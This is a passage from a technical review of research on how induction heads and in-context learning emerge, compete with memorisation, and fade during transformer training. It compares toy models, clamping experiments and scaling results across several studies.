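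dw/dt = (c₁/N)(exp(β) − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w exp(β)

Here N is the number of pairs in a sequence, c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone assigns to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. As the MLP memorises more, c₁ falls and the attention head learns more slowly. The head never forms if the MLP finishes memorising first.

The theory predicts that the time to learn copying is proportional to N. In separate experiments, the time the MLP needed to memorise K pairs grew as K^0.7. The threshold is the K at which these two times are equal, so it should grow as N^1.43. In the trained transformers, the exponent was 1.41. The MLP could memorise sets of 50,000 pairs, well above the threshold, so capacity was not the limit. This is strong evidence for the race, although only in a very simple task.

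According to the theory, once copying works, the gradient for memorising shrinks by a factor of exp(−w), so in-weights learning becomes extremely slow but does not stop. This corrects the claim that in-weights learning freezes, and it is consistent with the fading that Singh and colleagues observed.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reintroduce capacity as a factor. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never formed an induction head. Slowing the growth of first-layer attention to the previous state roughly doubled this threshold. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold tenfold. Both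 results support the idea of a race between memorising the chains and forming an induction head.

Above the threshold an induction head formed, but the network later switched to memorising unless there were more than about 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this second limit to capacity, mainly in the MLP that retrieves the stored chains. If they are right, the network starts with whichever solution it learns faster, and memorising later replaces an induction head only if the network has the capacity for it.

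### The order of learning

Guessing a context label closely resembles the first stage in Bietti's model, where the output matrix learns under uniform attention to favor tokens in the sequence. In Reddy's model, the target also shifts its attention towards the labels during this stage. No comparable shift could occur in Bietti's model, because its data have no separate class of labels. The experiment with β₂ suggests that the shift is a by-product. Bietti mainly explains why the output is learned first. Reddy's formula implies the same order but is meant to explain the jump.

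Bietti found that the second attention layer learns before the first, while Reddy saw both attention patterns appear together. The example with α = 9 shows how both findings can be right. The second layer's weights may be well developed while the target's attention is still spread out, because the first layer does not yet produce a clear signal for them to match. Attention maps can therefore fail to show what the second layer has learned, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) warn about their own maps in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*.

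Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with new transition probabilities for every sequence. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, used lists of token pairs and asked for the partner of one token. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a similar test with repeated sequences of random vectors. Together with the earlier studies, they give this picture:

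| Study | What it tracked | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Attention | Guessing context labels, then both attention patterns together |
| Muşat and colleagues | Parameters | Output, second layer, first layer |
| Edelman and colleagues | Parameters of a minimal model | Second layer, then first; less clear in full transformers |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Attention | Both patterns together |
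| *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* | Attention | Both patterns together, as the loss drops |
| Gibson and colleagues | Parameters of a simplified transformer | Both layers from the start, the second faster |

In the studies that tracked parameters, the second layer developed first, while in those that tracked attention, both patterns appeared at the same time. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from what each study measured. None of these studies found that the first layer developed before the second.

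That could still happen when previous-token information has other uses, as it does in real text. Gibson and colleagues saw a weak form of this. In their Markov chains, the next state is slightly more likely to be the one before the current state, so first-layer attention to the previous token helps prediction a little on its own. When they removed this correlation, that attention grew only as second-layer matching developed, rather than steadily from the start.

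### What makes the slow phase longer

Edelman and colleagues disagree with Reddy about whether an easy partial solution helps. Their transformers first predicted each state from how often it had appeared in the sequence, and only later took the current state into account. When the researchers trained on chains where these counts were uninformative, the transformers skipped most of the plateau and learned faster, even when tested on the original chains. In Reddy's task, however, removing the easy solution made most runs fail. Nguyen and Reddy saw something similar when they put equal numbers of both labels in every sequence, so that guessing the more common one no longer helped.

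The difference may depend on which parts of the network the easy solution trains. Guessing one of the labels in the context trains the classifier, which the induction head also needs. In Edelman's minimal model, the first layer attends to the current token when the model counts states, but the induction head requires it to attend to the previous token.

The length of the sequence matters too. Zucchet and colleagues found that the number of training steps before their transformers began to recall partners followed a power law:

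steps ≈ 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs thus makes the plateau about 4.8 times as long, close to the factor of four that Muşat and colleagues derived. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to develop jointly. Nguyen and Reddy's task needs only one, and the time grows linearly. But Gibson and colleagues, whose theory involves two layers, predict growth slower than linear, roughly N/log N for a sequence of N states. This may be because a longer Markov sequence contains more examples of each transition, whereas a longer list of pairs only adds distractors.

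Repetition shortens the plateau, which fits Reddy's result on burstiness. Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the requested token within the list made recall emerge up to four times sooner. But too much repetition hurt performance on lists without repeats, because the transformer could do well in training by choosing the most frequent partner.

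## Singh's account: three interacting parts, and an ability that can fade

Reddy's progress measures show which quantities rise together, but not which of them delays the others. Aaditya Singh of University College London and several groups of colleagues tested for such delays directly, by supplying parts of the induction circuit ready-made while a transformer learned the rest. They also trained transformers for much longer than usual and found that in-context learning can disappear after it emerges.

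### A task that only context can solve

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers on characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then one of the two again, and the transformer had to give its label. There were 50 characters and five labels. The researchers reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so memorising them could not help.

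The loss first settled at log 2 (about 0.69), when the transformer gave the two labels in the sequence roughly equal probability and so was right half the time. Then the loss dropped almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. The transformer did nearly as well on characters and pairs of labels that weren't in its training data, so it had learned a general rule.

Several of the eight second-layer heads became induction heads at the jump. The model reached about 98% accuracy with all of these eight heads except the strongest switched off, and about the same with only the strongest switched off. Removing any one of the other seven made almost no difference. Ablating one head at a time, as Anthropic did, can therefore make a working induction head look useless.

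The finished network did not need so many induction heads, but they sped up its training. Each second-layer head could learn the task when Singh and colleagues trained with only that head active, but the jump came later.

### Supplying one part at a time

Clamping means holding chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual. For example, a clamp can make a first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token from the first training step.

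A toy model shows what clamping can reveal. Singh and colleagues used three vectors, but single numbers are enough to see the idea. Let the loss be

½ (1 − abc)²

so that training has to bring the product of a, b and c to 1. If all three start at 0.1, the slope of the loss along a is only about 0.01, because b and c multiply it. Clamping c at 1 raises the slope to about 0.1, and clamping both b and c raises it to 0.9. With nothing clamped, the loss stays flat for a long time and then falls suddenly. With two numbers clamped, it falls smoothly from the start. So if a part of the circuit learns smoothly once everything else is in place, it probably has no interacting parts of its own.

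The researchers applied this to a network with a single induction head:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Jump lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar jump |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying in the second layer | Sharper jump, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 steps |
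| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three interacting subcircuits: the first layer, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward; matching in the second layer; and copying the label to the output. The evidence is best for matching and copying, because the model learned each one smoothly when it had only that part to learn. None of these runs tested the first layer that way, so the evidence for treating it as a single part is how much the jump sharpened when it was supplied.

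More classes and more labels both delayed the jump, but for different reasons. When matching and copying were each learned in isolation, adding classes slowed only matching, and adding labels slowed only copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models in the same way as more labels, because it gives the models more tokens to copy.

### Does the order match Bietti's?

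Bietti and Singh both treat copying as something a network has to learn, whereas earlier work had mostly assumed copying was easy and concentrated on matching. Bietti froze weights at random values, which removes one part and can show that another cannot be learned without it. Singh did the opposite, clamping activations at ideal values to supply working parts, which shows how easily the remaining part can be learned.

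Singh's results are compatible with Bietti's, but they do not confirm Bietti's top-down order, because Singh's 2024 study does not report an order. Its toy model could not produce one by itself, since a, b and c are interchangeable. In Reddy's formula, by contrast, the output parameter can start to grow alone.

The plateau at 50% fits Bietti's and Reddy's accounts better, since the transformer already favors labels from the context before it can identify the right one. But this is only weak evidence about the second layer, because first-layer heads also contributed directly to the output early in training and may have produced some of this preference.

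### In-context learning that fades

In an earlier study, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues kept each character's label the same throughout training. Every sequence had eight labelled characters, three of them from the same class as the final character, so the transformer could either memorise the label or copy it from the sequence. The transformer had 12 layers and saw 1,600 classes with 20 images each. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000 training steps in 2022, while the 2023 runs lasted up to 50 million.

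To test in-context learning, the researchers relabelled characters as 0 or 1 at random in each sequence. Accuracy rose well above chance (50%), peaked after the point where the earlier study had stopped, and then declined until the ability was gone. This decline didn't show in the training loss, which kept falling, or in accuracy on ordinary training sequences, which was 100%. In-weights learning slowly improved throughout, contrary to Reddy's original claim that it stops once copying works.

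Singh and colleagues varied the model and the data, with two runs per setting:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider embeddings | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More classes | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images per class, from 10 to 20 | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Zipfian classes, exponent 1 | Much later peak, slow decline |
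| Zipfian classes, exponent 2 | Never appears |
| Moderate weight decay on all layers | No decline in the time tested |
| Weight decay on attention layers only | Still declines |
| Weight decay on MLP layers or the image encoder only | Declines less |

Weight decay penalises large weights. Since MLP layers are a likely place to store memorised labels, the last two rows suggest that in-weights learning crowds out in-context learning. The result for width also supports this. When the researchers used data that only one strategy could solve, wider embeddings consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. In-context learning therefore probably declines more slowly in wider models because the two strategies interfere less, not because the models copy better.

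### What takes its place

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, trained on 12,800 classes. Each sequence had two labelled characters before the final one. The model did not switch to pure memorising when in-context learning faded.

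Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, and a test sequence swaps them. In-context learning would give 25 for X, the label next to X in the sequence. Late in training, the transformer gave 24 for X. Yet when 24 was missing from the sequence, the transformer did little better than chance. It had memorised which label belonged to X, but could only produce that label by copying it from the sequence. The study calls this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning".

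The two strategies share most of the second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier snapshots of the same run, behavior hardly changed, except in snapshots from the initial plateau. The switch between strategies came from the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. Each label no longer carried information about the character before it, so the second layer could select only by the label itself. The former induction heads still copied labels but no longer matched by context.

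The hybrid also helps in-context learning emerge. The same transformer learned very slowly when the researchers redrew the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work. It learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from the run with fixed labels. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with a network trained on data where only the hybrid could work. Its second layer also helped, but only if they took it after between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. Before that it had not learned enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

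They summarise this mix of cooperation and competition in another toy model:

loss = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + λ‖a‖²‖d‖²

L₁ is the error of in-context learning and L₂ the error of the hybrid. The vectors a and d stand for their respective versions of the first layer, and both errors depend on two shared vectors that stand for the second layer. In-context learning comes first because a is shorter than d and so faster to learn. But even when L₁ reaches zero, a loss of μ × L₂ remains, so d keeps growing. The last term penalises having both a and d, and a shrinks back to zero.

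If μ were zero, the faster strategy would stay. Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning is at a disadvantage because the final character and its match in the sequence are different images, which makes them harder to match. When they used the same image in both places, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer transformer and showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer one. This strongly supports the explanation, because the toy model suggested the experiment. It also means fixed labels allow in-context learning to fade but do not guarantee it.

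### Accuracy against simplicity

A more general explanation leaves out the circuits altogether. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, a group that includes Reddy, compare transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every sequence comes from one of the tasks seen in training. The generalising predictor allows for any task from the distribution that produced them. After N training steps, the log odds in favor of memorising are

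γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and C is how much more complex that predictor is, estimated by compressing its code and data. The constants α and γ describe how fast evidence accumulates. Early in training, C is larger than the first term, so the simpler, generalising predictor is favoured. If memorising keeps giving a lower loss, the first term eventually exceeds C and the memorising predictor is favoured instead.

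The switch comes at N = (C/γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, doubling C/ΔL would quadruple N. More tasks make memorising more complex and usually reduce its advantage, so the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. This fits the slower decline that Singh found with more classes. The formula may also explain the result with identical images, since identical images remove most of ΔL, which plays much the same role as μ.

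Wurgaft and colleagues used three fitted constants to closely predict transformers' outputs on three kinds of task, including in training runs left out of the fit. They also found that wider MLP layers favor memorising, which agrees with Singh's weight-decay experiments. But they do not identify which parts of a network change, and Singh's hybrid is neither of their two ideal predictors.

Fading can occur without competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel regression, a method that uses fixed features and cannot form circuits. The task was to infer a linear rule from examples. As the amount of training data increased, the method first learned the average of the training rules, then came close to the general solution, and finally memorised the individual rules. The general solution is roughly a simplified version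 of the memorising one, so the method approaches it before memorising the rules.

A rise and fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that two circuits are competing. Singh's case is stronger because the weight-swapping experiments traced the change to the first layer.

### Fixed and redrawn labels

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, gave each Omniglot character a label of 0 or 1 and varied the probability of that label persisting from one training step to the next. When the labels in the prompt were reliable, transformers mostly relied on context unless a character's label had roughly a 97.5% chance or more of persisting at each step. When the labels never changed, some transformers began with in-context learning and gradually shifted to using memorised labels.

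The shift can also go the other way. When Ku and colleagues made memorising easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, the transformer memorised first and used context later. When the prompt always indicated the correct label, transformers still relied on it at the end of training, even with fixed labels. This second result does not contradict Singh, because these runs lasted only 50,000 steps, a thousandth as long as the longest runs in 2023.

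Bietti's data are at the other extreme because no pairing lasts beyond its sequence. The weights cannot store an answer that would replace the induction head, so one would expect the head to last however long training continues. This is an inference from the design of the data, not a measured result. The same inference applies to Singh's 2024 task.

Anthropic's flat score is harder to compare with Singh's results, but there are at least three reasons why the two need not conflict:

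- Much of what a language model copies is specific to one text, like the invented surname in a novel. Such cases resemble redrawn labels, and memorising cannot replace copying there.
- Olsson and colleagues measured the score on ordinary text. In Singh's task, accuracy on ordinary training sequences also stayed perfect, and only relabelled characters revealed the decline.
- Language has a very large number of words with a Zipfian distribution, and both properties delayed the decline in Singh's experiments. Anthropic's models may simply not have trained for long enough.

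### Signs of fading in language models

In *Dual Process Learning* (2024), Anand, Lepori and colleagues report the closest test in language models. They used a small classifier to read a word's part of speech from the activations of MultiBERTs, models that fill in missing words, at checkpoints saved during training. In sentences of the form "The dog is happy", they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so only position could reveal which was which. The classifier's accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. They saw the same fading in Pythia-1.4B.

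For real words, the benefit of context declined more slowly, and it lasted longer for rare words than for common ones. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the MultiBERTs increasingly relied on the word itself rather than its position. This is quite similar to Singh's test with swapped labels, although it concerns grammar rather than copying. In a small synthetic version of the task, Anand and colleagues preserved the ability by regularly resetting the token vectors during training. Resetting has much the same effect as redrawing labels, because no stored information about a token lasts.

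Yin and Steinhardt's later paper, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed seven Pythia models and found a different pattern in few-shot learning. Induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000 and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on few-shot tasks kept improving. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, so a head can stop performing induction without any loss of in-context learning.

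Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested whether models copy the nearest example or apply definitions given in the prompt. Each prompt assigns new endings to made-up words, for instance "-or" for big and "-um" for one, and then asks for a combination it has not shown. In OLMo-2-7B, the nearest example influenced the answer more than the requested meaning did early in training. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but the model did not beat chance until about 1.5 trillion. Since the endings change with every prompt, memorised answers could not have replaced simple copying, which instead gave way to a more demanding use of the context.
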